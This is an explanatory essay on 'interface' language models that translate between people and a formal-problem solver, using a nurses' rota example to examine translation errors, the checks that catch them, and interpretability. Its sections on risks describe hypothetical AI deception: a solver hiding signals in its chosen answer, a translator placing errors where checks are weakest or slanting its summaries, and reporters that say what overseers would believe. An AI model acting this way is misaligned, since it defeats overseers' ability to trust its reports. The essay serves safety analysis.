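# What It Would Mean for an Interface Language Model to Be Well Understood

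## What is an interface language model, and why should it be well understood?

An interface language model is a language model that translates between people and a more powerful AI system. The powerful system, the solver, works only on formal problems, which means problems in a language with rules so exact that a program can check a proposed answer. The interface model, or translator, turns a person's request into a problem of this sort and then turns the solver's answer back into ordinary language. (Language models are the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They learn to produce text by practising on very large amounts of it.)

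The design comes from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep powerful AI systems from doing harm. Some researchers in the field worry most that a system much more capable than people, and trained on a great deal about how they think, might manipulate them without their noticing. One way to lower this risk is to keep the most capable system from learning about people. It could still prove theorems, lay out circuits or plan schedules, but it could not take requests in English. A second, much weaker model is the natural candidate for that job. People would rely on this second model because they understand it well, but the proposals offer little detail on how well they would have to understand it, or in what sense.

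### From request to answer

A hospital ward manager is planning a four-weekend rota for four nurses (Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev). The manager types that every nurse gets a weekend off and that at least two nurses must be on duty each weekend.

Inbound translation comes first. The interface model picks a symbol, say Off(n, w), to mean that nurse n has weekend w off, and writes two conditions:

- ∀n ∃w Off(n, w). In words: for every nurse n there is a weekend w that n has off.
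- For every weekend w, Off(n, w) holds for at most two nurses n.

With four nurses on the ward, "at most two off" means "at least two on duty". Together the two lines make up the formal statement, which gives the correct reading of the manager's request. English allows other readings, and a translator could pick one of them.

The solver receives the two conditions and nothing else. It has no need of the word "nurse", and a cautious designer could replace the names with numbers. What remains is a grid of sixteen cells, each of them either "off" or "on duty". That allows 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rotas, of which 6,510 meet both conditions. The solver may return any of the 6,510, for example this one:

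| | Weekend 1 | Weekend 2 | Weekend 3 | Weekend 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | off | on duty | on duty | on duty |
| Ben | on duty | off | on duty | on duty |
| Chloe | on duty | on duty | off | on duty |
| Dev | on duty | on duty | on duty | off |

A proof checker then confirms that the answer fits the formal statement. It makes eight checks here, looking for at least one "off" in each row and no more than two in each column. For a theorem, the solver would produce a proof and the checker would go through it line by line. The checker can be a far simpler program than the solver, because verifying a proof is much easier than finding one. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark gives the example of a proof checker that takes only 350 lines of Python. People have to trust those 350 lines but not whatever found the proof. However, the checker cannot confirm that the formal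 statement is the one the manager meant.

The last step is outbound translation, in which the interface model turns the grid into a sentence saying that Ana is off on the first weekend, Ben on the second, and so on. If no rota met the conditions, the solver would return a proof of that, and the interface model would have to explain to the manager that her requirements conflict.

Researchers already build systems of this kind. Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequent-Prover*, trained language models to write formal statements for Z3, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. To find out whether a claim follows from some premises, the model has Z3 check whether the premises can all be true together, and whether they can all be true while the claim is false. The claim follows if the first is possible and the second is not. *LeanSide* (2026) translates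 undergraduates' written proofs into Lean, a language for machine-checkable mathematics, and translates the checker's output back into feedback that the students can follow. In *Safin-1.5* (2026), a language model formalises the problem and fills in a table that links each formal element to its meaning in the original text, while a separate symbolic solver searches for the proof.

Systems that use Z3 or Lean as the solver are evidence that the translation step can work in practice. But Z3 and Lean are conventional programs that people don't generally consider dangerous, and the safety argument concerns a solver that is itself a very capable AI.

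### Where the design comes from

AI safety researchers have long discussed "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, connected that discussion to the theorem provers and algebra systems that mathematicians already use. The argument for keeping knowledge of people out of the powerful part comes from Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), who urged the field in *Thoughts on Human Models* to put more work into advanced AI without "human models", meaning learned models of what people prefer, approve of or think.

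Kumar and Garrabrant's main reason was that an AI with a model of people is harder to audit. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and reviewers like the design. If the AI knows about transit and nothing about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If the AI also has an accurate model of what reviewers approve of, the design may look good because the AI fitted it to the reviewers. They compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material. As that student's score rises, it becomes a worse measure of what the student knows. They also worried that any system may differ slightly from what its designers intended. A faulty system with a good psychological model of people has more ways to do damage, because it already has most of what it would need to manipulate them.

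Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged the main difficulty, which is that somebody has to turn vague wishes into exact tasks. They wanted this done by humans alone or by systems that do not model humans. An interface model does not meet that condition, because no system can translate English requests without some grasp of what English speakers mean. The two-part design is a compromise that keeps human models out of the most capable part and allows them in a weaker one.

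One argument critics made in the comments was that a system without human models will always be of limited use. They reasoned that an AI could behave in an enormous number of ways, and each bit of information about what people want cuts that number in half. A really useful AI needs many such bits, and an AI that has them understands people, whether or not anyone intended it to. The two-part design partly answers this, because the formal statement can carry the necessary bits one request at a time and the solver need not store them, but the solver can still learn about people from the requests. Kumar and Garrabrant conceded that even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who set them, and a solver that learned from thousands of staff rotas could work out a fair amount about the working week.

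Another critic disputed the claim that modelling people is close to manipulating them. The critic argued that, by that standard, a police department should hesitate to train a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve, because it might be close to a model that plans the perfect crime.

Garrabrant later stated the claim more carefully in a conversation with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, transcribed in *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). He explained that what matters is how close two kinds of reasoning look to an overseer who inspects the system's internals. With twenty years of serious effort, such an overseer might learn to tell reasoning about physics from reasoning about people, but Garrabrant saw no hope of telling legitimate reasoning about people from manipulative reasoning about people. This is awkward for the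 two-part design. Overseeing the solver requires only the first distinction, but overseeing the interface model requires the second, because its ordinary work already involves reasoning about people.

Shah agreed that physics requires less modelling of people than sales or marketing does, but had two worries about systems that know nothing about people. First, human supervisors can make a system safer by judging its reasoning as well as its output, and this feedback inevitably conveys information about humans. A solver that gets feedback only from a proof checker lacks this safeguard and may reason in ways nobody anticipated. Second, ignorance of people might well protect against a system somewhat smarter than humans, but it might not protect against a vastly smarter one. If such a system had its own goals, it would probably seek resources, and so have a reason to learn about the people who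 control them, perhaps very quickly.

In the discussion that followed, Donald Hobson suggested a general solver for differential equations as an example of a powerful system that doesn't need to model people. He later proposed a design that pairs a chat model with a formal prover. The prover, ZFCbot, learns only to find proofs from the ZFC axioms, the standard foundation of mathematics, and its parameters stay fixed after training. The chat model, ChatMathsGPT, can query the prover while learning to predict text. Training on mathematics papers would teach it to connect informal arguments with formal ones, and training on discussions of politics or economics would teach it to pose toy problems in game theory. Hobson hoped the pair could write new papers on the theory behind AI safety.

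How separate the parts are depends on choices Hobson left open. The chat model could send the prover plain formal strings, or it could have access to the prover's internal numbers, which would make the pair more powerful and harder to interpret. The prover could also train on the queries the chat model keeps sending, which would let data pass from the chat model to the prover.

Variengien (2024), in *The case for training frontier AIs on Sumerian-only corpus*, proposed a version without formal mathematics. Developers would translate a large scientific corpus into Sumerian, a language that died out some 4,000 years ago, train a "scientist AI" on that corpus alone, and keep it in a secure environment. A less capable "reporter" would translate its output into English, but only when the output concerned medical research. The scientist AI could then manipulate people only by first tricking the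 reporter. If it escaped, it would have trouble manipulating anyone online, and any Sumerian outside the study of ancient texts would reveal it. The language barrier is incomplete, since an AI can also communicate in mathematical notation, computer code or images. The proposal also has no proof checker, so a medical answer could be harmful in ways that neither the reporter nor its readers would detect.

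Other proposals replace the translator or leave it out. In *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, people pose the question in formal terms themselves, and only a provably correct answer leaves the sealed system. The main obstacle is that nobody has mathematical definitions of the questions worth asking. *Announcing Atlas Computing* describes tools that would let users write their own specifications and then question them, without any machine learning at that stage. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) adds a formal model of the world, so that a proof can cover what an AI system does outside the computer. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes that regulators publish their formal rules together with small language models that help produce proofs that an AI's answer complies with them. It treats the correctness of the rules as a separate problem.

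The British government's research agency ARIA once planned a "gatekeeper" that would hold AI systems to formal safety requirements. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* of 2026 moves away from that plan, partly because timely international agreement on it has become less likely.

### Why the risk moves to the translator

A comment on *Provably Safe AI*, a review of a paper by Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, sets out the problem in steps. Someone asks for flight software that prevents anyone from flying the plane into a building. One AI turns that request into a formal specification. A second AI writes the software and a proof that it meets the specification, and a simple program checks the proof. The second AI does not have to be safe, because nobody runs its software until the proof has passed. But the first AI does have to be safe, because if its specification fails to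 capture what the person wanted, every later step can go perfectly and the plane can still hit a building. The specification might also be a mass of mathematics that no person can read.

How much this matters depends on the request. One of the proposal's defenders pointed out that some safety conditions are simple and reusable, such as the condition that a program never writes outside its own memory. Another commenter noted that nobody can write down a formula that picks out pictures of dogs. The best available definition is whatever a trained neural network computes. The nurses' rota is closer to the simple case, because its formal statement is two lines long and a manager who had learned the notation could check it. But most managers haven't learned it, and most useful requests need longer formal statements.

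One participant in a debate about Hobson's design also saw the language model as the greater concern, for a different reason. The question was which of the two parts was more likely to contain a "mesa-optimizer", a piece of a trained network that pursues a goal of its own, and the participant firmly chose the language model. They argued that the prover only proves what it receives, so the language model has to think up the theorems, which requires modeling the people who write papers. The model can infer from its training text that nobody has yet solved the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. A request for a solution would therefore have to pretend to come from the future, say from 2045. The model might then infer that AI systems write the papers in 2045 and produce whatever it predicts those systems would write, so the paper would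 be only as trustworthy as the systems it imagined.

The counterargument was that training is unlikely to produce such an elaborate picture of the future in a model, because it would improve the model's predictions by at most one bit, and only in rare cases. Hobson had in mind something cruder, a vast collection of shallow rules for turning text into mathematical queries.

An interface model that only translates does not have to invent theorems, so the story about 2045 fits it poorly. Hobson's reply matters more here. If a translator is a collection of shallow rules, people have much less to fear from it. But whether it is one depends on what training has produced inside the particular network, and someone would have to look for the evidence.

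Such evidence is valuable because of the translator's position in the system. The translator is the one part that must model people, so everything Kumar and Garrabrant feared about human models applies to it. It is also the only part that people hear from. The manager who reads "Ana is off on the first weekend" has no other account to check it against, and if she judges the translator by whether its explanations sound right, she is doing the kind of audit that Kumar and Garrabrant considered weak.

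The solver could also try to influence people through the translator. It can choose among 6,510 valid rotas, all of which would pass the checker, and its choice could carry a short hidden signal of almost 13 bits. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* proposes asking for the first valid answer in a fixed order, so that only one answer is acceptable. The solver could still withhold or delay that answer to push people towards a different question.

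### What is inside a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words, or punctuation marks. "Every nurse gets a weekend off" is about six tokens. For each token, the model looks up a list of numbers, a few thousand long in a model of modest size. The list then passes through several dozen layers, and each layer adds its results to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and it carries everything that one layer passes to a later one.

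A typical layer first uses attention to move information between tokens. When the model reaches "off", for example, attention can bring in information from "nurse" and "weekend", so that the numbers at "off" reflect who is off and when. A block of neurons then processes each token separately. Each neuron adds up its inputs, weighting some more than others, and passes the sum through a fixed curve. The result is the neuron's activation, though researchers also use "activations" loosely for all the intermediate numbers a model computes on a given input. Activations change with every input to the model, while the parameters, or weights, which determine how much each of a neuron's inputs counts, stay the same after training. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

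Training sets the model's parameters. The model predicts the next token of some existing text, and the training loss measures how poor the prediction was. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit and a probability of one eighth gives a loss of 3 bits. An automatic procedure then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over as many as trillions of tokens. Nobody writes down the rules that the model ends up following, and although the developers have every number in the network, they do not know what most of the numbers are for.

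Two other kinds of training matter for a translator. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, often a larger one. Ganguly and colleagues combined the two. They had a "teacher" model attempt each problem several times, kept the attempts that reached the right answer using a meaningful Z3 check, and trained smaller models to imitate them. A second round of training made well-supported attempts more likely and poorly supported ones less likely.

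Their smallest model went from 85.6% to 97.0% correct answers per attempt. The share of problems it got right on all four attempts rose from 64.1% to 91.7%, which is the more relevant measure for a translator people would use every day. But both figures count correct final answers, and a model can reach a correct answer from a formal statement that misrepresents the question.

The models in *Sequent-Prover* have 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, which is roughly the scale of current work. "Small" has no official definition, but in 2026 it usually means up to about ten billion parameters, with 27 billion at the outer edge. GPT-2, which counted as large when OpenAI released it in 2019, had 1.5 billion. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 4 billion takes up 8 gigabytes and runs on a good laptop, while the largest models with published parameters have a trillion or more. Even a small translator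 contains billions of numbers that nobody has labelled.

Three kinds of evidence could support a claim that people understand such a model well, however "understand" is defined. The first is mechanistic explanations, which describe how a network's internal parts produce its outputs. They could show whether the method the model uses to translate "every nurse gets a weekend off" into the right formula will also work on the next request. The second is behavioural predictability, which is how well people can predict what the model will do on inputs they have not tried. It could show how often the model will mistranslate and on what sort of request. The third is training-data transparency, which is the extent to which outsiders can learn, search and verify what the model was trained on. It could show what the model had the opportunity to learn, including knowledge about people that it doesn't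 need for translation.

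## Which translation errors would a proof checker miss?

A proof checker has no access to the English request, so it misses any translation error that produces a statement the solver can work on. On the nurses' ward, a single such error can make an easy request impossible to satisfy.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The accurate translation of "every nurse gets a weekend off" was ∀n ∃w Off(n, w), which lets each nurse have a different weekend. Suppose the interface model swaps the two quantifiers, the symbols for "for every" (∀) and "there is" (∃):

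- ∃w ∀n Off(n, w). In words: there is a weekend w that every nurse n has off.

The manager's sentence can be read this way, and a manager planning a staff outing might even mean it this way. But the other condition still allows at most two nurses off on any weekend, so the formal statement now both requires and forbids a weekend with all four nurses off. The solver returns a short proof that no rota exists, and the checker accepts the proof because it is valid. The interface model then tells the manager that her requirements conflict. This accurately reports what the solver proved, even though 6,510 rotas would have suited her.

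If the translation drops the staffing condition, 50,625 rotas satisfy the remaining conditions, and about 87% of them leave the ward short-staffed on at least one weekend. If "at least two on duty" becomes "more than two on duty", only 24 rotas remain, but the manager would be happy with any of them and would probably never notice the mistake. For requests like this one, a formal statement that is too weak allows answers the person would reject, while one that is too strong excludes good answers, in the worst case all of them.

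A false report that no rota exists is harder to catch than a bad rota, because it gives the manager no rota to inspect and comes with a machine-checked proof. The computer scientist Brando Miranda (2026) makes the strong claim, in *Asking the Right Question*, that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof at all.

### How often small models make such errors

Most measurements of inbound translation come from mathematics, where researchers call the task autoformalization and the target language is usually Lean. A formal statement "compiles" if Lean accepts it as well formed. Establishing that it means the same as the English is much harder. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that no sound automatic method exists for comparing a formal statement with an informal one. Researchers therefore use large language models as judges and check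 a sample of the verdicts against human judgments.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on translating 227 statements from university textbooks on algebra, topology and analysis. It accepted an output only if it compiled and two judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both gave it at least 9 out of 10 for keeping the meaning. On 59 outputs from a separate system, this rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 54 times. Kimina-Autoformalizer, a 7-billion-parameter model built for this task, attempted 217 of the statements once each. 73 of its outputs compiled, and the judges accepted 27 of those. Two newer models reviewed the 46 rejected outputs and confirmed 44 as mistranslations, so at least 60% of the outputs that compiled had a different meaning from the textbook statement. For Herald, another 7-billion-parameter model, the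 figure was at least 47%. Many of the errors were crude, such as statements that are true whatever the textbook said.

*MathForm* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on six collections of problems, using a judge that agreed with human experts on 89% of 200 examples. Each model had eight attempts per problem and succeeded if any attempt passed. On combinatorics, Kimina-Autoformalizer produced a translation that compiled for 95% of the problems and one with the right meaning for 16%. The team's own model, MathForm-8B, reached 93% and 47%. An earlier study, *Mathesis* (2025), allowed one attempt per problem and found a smaller gap between the two rates on high-school competition problems.

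| Study | Model | Test set | Compiled | Compiled with the right meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Herald, 7 billion | University textbooks, 1 attempt | 22% | 10% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Kimina-Autoformalizer, 7 billion | University textbooks, 1 attempt | 34% | 12% |
| *Mathesis* | Kimina-Autoformalizer, 7 billion | High-school competitions, 1 attempt | 83% | 61% |
| Pu and colleagues | Kimina-Autoformalizer, 7 billion | Combinatorics, best of 8 | 95% | 16% |
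| Pu and colleagues | MathForm, 8 billion | Combinatorics, best of 8 | 93% | 47% |
| Pu and colleagues | MathForm, 8 billion | Competition mathematics, best of 8 | 100% | 95% |

The best-of-eight figures overstate how useful the models would be in practice, because a user who gets eight formal statements doesn't know which of them is right. MathForm-8B's score may also be partly due to its training, which rewarded it for outputs approved by a smaller model from the same family as the judge, although human reviewers confirmed its lead on two of the algebra collections. The results show most clearly that accuracy depends heavily on the subject. The same model can be nearly perfect on competition problems, which dominate the available training data, and wrong more often than right on combinatorics. A nurses' rota is a combinatorial problem, though a far easier one than those in the test.

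Much larger models do better. Zhang and colleagues also ran GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the statements each produced in a single attempt. The reviewers attributed only 4 of the 54 rejected outputs to translation errors and most of the others to the judge. Both models may have been trained on the textbooks, but the task is clearly within reach of current AI. The two-part design, however, calls for a small translator that people understand.

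Giving a translator the compiler's error messages helps, but it also leads to more mistakes that the compiler can't detect. With no tools, GPT-5.2 wrote 54 statements that compiled, and the judges rejected 9 of them. When the model could read the error messages and try again, 203 compiled and the judges rejected 76. The number of accepted statements nearly tripled, from 45 to 127. But many translations that Lean would have flagged now compiled with errors Lean can't detect, because one way to fix a statement that won't compile is to change what it says.

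### Which checks catch which errors

Besides using the proof checker, a hospital could have the formal statement translated back into English, have a second model translate the request independently, or ask a person who knows the notation to read the formula. How well each check works depends on what caused the error.

| Cause of the error | Proof checker | Translation back into English | Second translator | Human reader |
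|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random slip | No | Usually, if someone compares it with the request | Usually | Usually, if the statement is short |
| Systematic misreading | No | Only if the new wording exposes it | Only if it reads the request differently | Only if the reader knows the conventions |
| Particular input | No | Usually, if someone compares it with the request | Yes, unless the same input misleads it | Usually, if someone reads that statement |
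| Goal of the translator's own | No | Not reliably, if the same model does it | Yes, unless it shares the goal | Only if the error is one the reader can see |

A random slip is an error that the model makes on one attempt and would probably avoid on the next. A second translator is a good defence because it is unlikely to slip in the same place. For the rota, a program can check both formal statements against all 65,536 grids and find one that satisfies only one of them. It might find the grid that gives Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev a different weekend each, and the manager then only has to say whether she would accept it. Mathematical statements are harder to compare. Min and colleagues report that BEq+, one of the better automatic methods, recognises only 48.3% of equivalent pairs. Two correct translations would therefore often appear to differ in meaning.

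An experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many errors a second attempt could expose. They ran GPT-5.2 with eight combinations of tools. With every tool switched on, it produced 67 statements that compiled but failed the judges. For 34 of these, at least one other combination led to a version that passed. For the remaining 33 none did, which suggests that the model misreads some statements consistently. (The judges were sometimes at fault, since human reviewers considered 13 of the 67 correct.)

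Translating a formula back into English can miss an error made when the formula was first written. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, had large models formalise 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, translate each formula back into English, and formalise that English again. The solver Z3 then checked whether the two formulas were equivalent. But suppose the first step swaps the quantifiers in the rota. An accurate back-translation would be "there is a weekend that all the nurses have off", and formalising that sentence gives the same wrong formula, so the check passes. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that a condition dropped in the first step can go undetected in the same way.

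One of them judged 25 of the first formulas without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were right, but so were 8 of the 11 that had failed. The sample is small, but it suggests that many alarms come from the later steps.

To catch an error in the first step, someone has to compare the new English sentence with the original request. The manager can do this without learning any notation, and she would question a sentence that left nobody on the ward for a weekend. But the back-translation might read "every nurse gets a weekend off", which is as ambiguous as her own sentence, and she would approve it.

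Systematic misreadings are more troublesome because they recur. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) gives the example of "positive", which people use for numbers above zero and sometimes for zero too. A model that always picks one meaning will pick it again when translating back. A second translator helps only if it makes different mistakes, and language models from different developers tend to make some of the same ones.

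Another approach is to test what follows from the formal statement. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) have a language model write some statements that should follow from the original English and some that should not, then use Lean to check whether each follows from the formal version. For the rota, one test would be whether the formula forces all four nurses off together. On their own benchmark, the method caught 89.6% of the mistranslations, compared with 63.3% for a language model acting as judge, and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the correct translations. But a model has to write the tests, and if it misreads the English in the same way as the translator, the tests will contain the same mistake.

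The remaining check is a human reader. Miranda argues that people can read a theorem's statement and leave the proof to the machine, because the statement is often a few lines long even when the proof runs to hundreds of pages. Reading a formal statement correctly is still hard. In *ReForm*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had experts examine formal statements that other people had written for two standard test collections, and the experts found errors of meaning in 16.4% of one and 38.5% of the other.

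Zhang and colleagues give an example of a translation that readers can misjudge. A textbook exercise asks for a proof that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The Lean version looks like a word-for-word translation. But some matrices have no inverse, and Lean's standard library sets the "inverse" of such a matrix to zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition but does not contain the identity. Three human reviewers gave the translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. A ward manager would be no better at judging a formula that depended on a convention she didn't know.

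Some errors appear only on particular inputs. *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (2026) tested four leading models by having them translate the same statement in two wordings. On undergraduate mathematics, the two results agreed in only 19.1% to 49.5% of cases, depending on the model. Most disagreements arose because at least one version failed to compile, and when both compiled they nearly always meant the same thing. Rewording therefore tends to cause failures that people can see. An error may be harder to notice when a problem resembles one the model has memorised. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) tests for this by changing one number in a problem and asking a judge whether the formal version changed too. If the manager changed "two on duty" to three and the translator kept writing two, the formal statement would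 be valid but would express last month's request. Someone might also plant a backdoor that causes an error when a request contains a certain trigger. In either case, a check on the affected request has a fair chance of catching the error, but tests on a sample of other requests would miss it.

Unlike the errors above, errors that serve a goal need not be random. The studies above did not look for such errors, and a small model trained only to translate may never make any. But a translator with a goal could put its errors where the checks are weakest. For example, it could choose a wrong formula that depends on an obscure convention, then describe it in the manager's own words. Using a different model for the back-translation would make this harder, unless the two models share the goal or coordinate.

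### Errors on the way back

The interface model can also make errors in outbound translation, and these are harder for the manager to catch. She can recognise a misreading of her own request, but she learns what the solver found only through the interface model's output.

The solver might return a rota that gives Ana three weekends off and everyone else one:

| | Weekend 1 | Weekend 2 | Weekend 3 | Weekend 4 |
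|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | off | off | off | on duty |
| Ben | off | on duty | on duty | on duty |
| Chloe | on duty | off | on duty | on duty |
| Dev | on duty | on duty | off | on duty |

This is one of the 6,510 valid rotas. "Everyone gets a weekend off, and at least two nurses are always on duty" is a true summary of it, but omits the one fact that Ben, Chloe and Dev would want to know. If the interface model left that fact out so that the manager would approve the rota faster, the summary would be slanted as well as incomplete. A third possible error is false confidence. A fluent summary can easily imply that no rota exists when the solver only ran out of time, or that a rota is the fairest when the solver only showed that it was valid.

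The proof checker reads none of these sentences. A second model could turn the summary into a formal claim, and a program could test whether the claim holds for the grid. That would expose a false statement, such as the claim that Ana has only one weekend off, but not an omission, because every part of an incomplete summary can be true. Translation can also reverse the meaning. In the Texas experiment, Amrollahi and colleagues found that clauses suspending a duty sometimes came back into English as positive statements, so the next formula had the opposite meaning. The simplest protection for a small rota is to show the manager the grid, but there is no equivalent for a long proof.

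Having people check the summaries and rewarding the accurate ones may not train these errors away. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and a predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show if the AI carries out a given plan. Some plans end with the diamond gone and a tampered camera that still shows it. To forecast that picture, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere. The designers therefore add a reporter, which can use the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer.

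Training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator puts the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator answers with what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the video. People are right in the training cases, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss, and the human-checked answers don't favour the direct translator. If people get some answers wrong, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistakes. After training, if the diamond is gone but the camera would fool a person, the direct translator reports that it is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

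Several proposed repairs try to reward something other than the answers. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses one that rewards reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator can also earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations that fit the video. If imitating a person is much simpler than translating the predictor's knowledge, this strategy is also simpler than translating, so a preference for simple models would not remove it.

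An interface model trained on summaries that managers had approved could likewise learn to say what a manager would conclude. The two-part design has one advantage over the vault because its solver's output is a formal object. Developers can use a program to generate large grids and compute facts about them that people would often get wrong, then train the interface model on the correct answers. A human simulator would do badly on those questions. But this works only where a program can supply the answer, and no program can determine which true facts about a rota a particular manager needs to hear.

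### What gets past every check

Suppose the hospital applies every check to every request. A second translator from another developer writes its own formula, a program compares the two formulas, the manager reads the back-translation, and a colleague who knows the notation reads the formal statement.

A misreading can still go unnoticed if nobody's wording exposes it. Suppose weekends on this ward begin with the Friday night shift, but both translators assume Saturday and Sunday, so their formulas agree. The sentence translated back for the manager contains "weekend", which she reads in her own sense, and the colleague sees only the symbol w. Similarly, in the study by Zhang and colleagues, both judges and two of three human reviewers accepted a formal statement about infinite series. A later check in Lean showed that the statement assumed a stronger form of convergence than the textbook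 did. Understanding the translator would help if it revealed how the model interprets "weekend", because the manager could then correct it.

Rare inputs are a problem if they mislead both translators, which is more likely if the two models learned from the same text. The colleague may then be the only real check, and few people read a formula closely after seeing a thousand correct ones. Understanding the model would require knowing in advance which kinds of request make it depart from its usual method.

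A translator with a goal of its own would have reason to use these gaps, and it could still translate every other request perfectly. Outside checks also do little to catch a true summary that leaves out what matters. The sentence about the rota in which Ana has three weekends off would be the same whether the model left out her extra weekends because it judged them unimportant or because it predicted that the manager would object to them. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to find out what the model's choice of words depended on.

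## What counts as understanding a neural network?

An interface model's choice of words depends on its input and parameters. Anyone who has the model's files can read every parameter, record every activation, repeat any run exactly, or change a single number and run the model again. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares this to being a physicist who could see and move every atom. Yet researchers with all this access say they do not understand how the networks work.

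The complete record does explain something. Suppose the ward's translator turns "every nurse gets a weekend off" into the correct formula. A list of every multiplication and addition in that run, several billion for each token, proves that the sentence leads to that formula. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such a list the "straightforward explanation", and every network has one. But nobody could comprehend it, and it would not help anyone predict what the translator will write if the manager types "each nurse" next time.

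Understanding therefore has to mean something other than having all the numbers, and researchers disagree about what. Some accept a short description of how the network came about. Others want a simple algorithm that responds to experiments as the network does, or a calculation that predicts the network's performance from its structure.

### A short description of how the network came about

Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students learn to follow such code in an ordinary course. The trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) conclude that people understand only what they can describe compactly. For a trained network, the compact description is the recipe that produced it: the architecture (how the layers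 fit together), the objective (what the loss measures), the learning rule (how training adjusts the weights) and a reference to the training data.

Lillicrap and Kording consider a description good if it lets people build a working system and useful variants of it. The training recipe meets this test. They would also accept a description of the trained network if it let programmers write a powerful network directly, without training. They knew of no such description and doubted that one exists for complex tasks.

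Lillicrap and Kording explain the doubt with two games. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but a player who follows just three rules never loses. No such set of rules is known for Go. Any short list leaves out a great many rules that would still improve play, which is why people have not become champions just by reading books on Go. Networks that recognise photographs seem to be closer to Go. At the time, researchers could not readily compress them below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not make sense of even the compressed versions. Lillicrap and Kording attribute this to the world, which is full of facts that follow from no general principle, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them.

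A manual could hold the rules of an interface model's formal language, but not everything the model has to know about English. For example, no short rule specifies what "weekend" means on a ward with a Friday night shift. Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate that a person's knowledge of their own language takes up more than a megabyte, about as much as the text of a long novel.

Some scientists hope for a description at an intermediate level, as temperature and pressure describe a gas without tracking individual atoms. Lillicrap and Kording object that this works for a gas because its atoms are interchangeable, while each cell in a brain may be different. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), a review that discusses their proposal, is a little more hopeful, because only certain sets of weights work well and what they have in common might give a shorter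 description than the weights themselves.

The review also points to the recipe's main weakness, which is that it includes the dataset, and the dataset is not compact at all. Without the dataset, the recipe shows how the translator learned but not what it learned. If the training examples swapped the quantifiers, the same code would produce a model that swaps them too.

### An algorithm that predicts the effect of interventions

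Mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for mechanistic explanations, applies its standard to the trained network itself. Under this standard, a simple algorithm explains a network if its steps correspond to things that happen inside the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, give the idea a mathematical form. The test consists of transplanting activations from one run into another:

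1. Write down an algorithm, and state which neurons carry the result of each step.
2. Run the network on an input, called the base.
3. Run it on a different input, the source, and record the activations of the neurons that belong to one step.
4. Run the base again, but force those neurons to take the recorded values.
5. Make the same substitution in the algorithm, and check whether the two outputs agree.

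Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of transplants whose results the algorithm predicts correctly. A score of 1 means it got every one right.

In the worked example, a network receives two pairs of shapes and should answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" if only one does. The obvious algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair, and compares the results. Take the base input "pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square". Only the first pair matches, so the answer is false. In the source input "square, pentagon, triangle, triangle", only the second pair matches. If certain neurons carry the result for the second pair, copying their values from the source run into the base run should change the base answer to true, and it does. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs and 6,561 combinations of base and source, few enough for a computer to try them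 all.

The network passes every test, but only because Geiger and colleagues set its weights by hand to follow the algorithm. When they trained a network on the same task, they couldn't tell from the weights whether it used the algorithm. They had to search for combinations of neurons that behaved like the algorithm's steps, and they found some.

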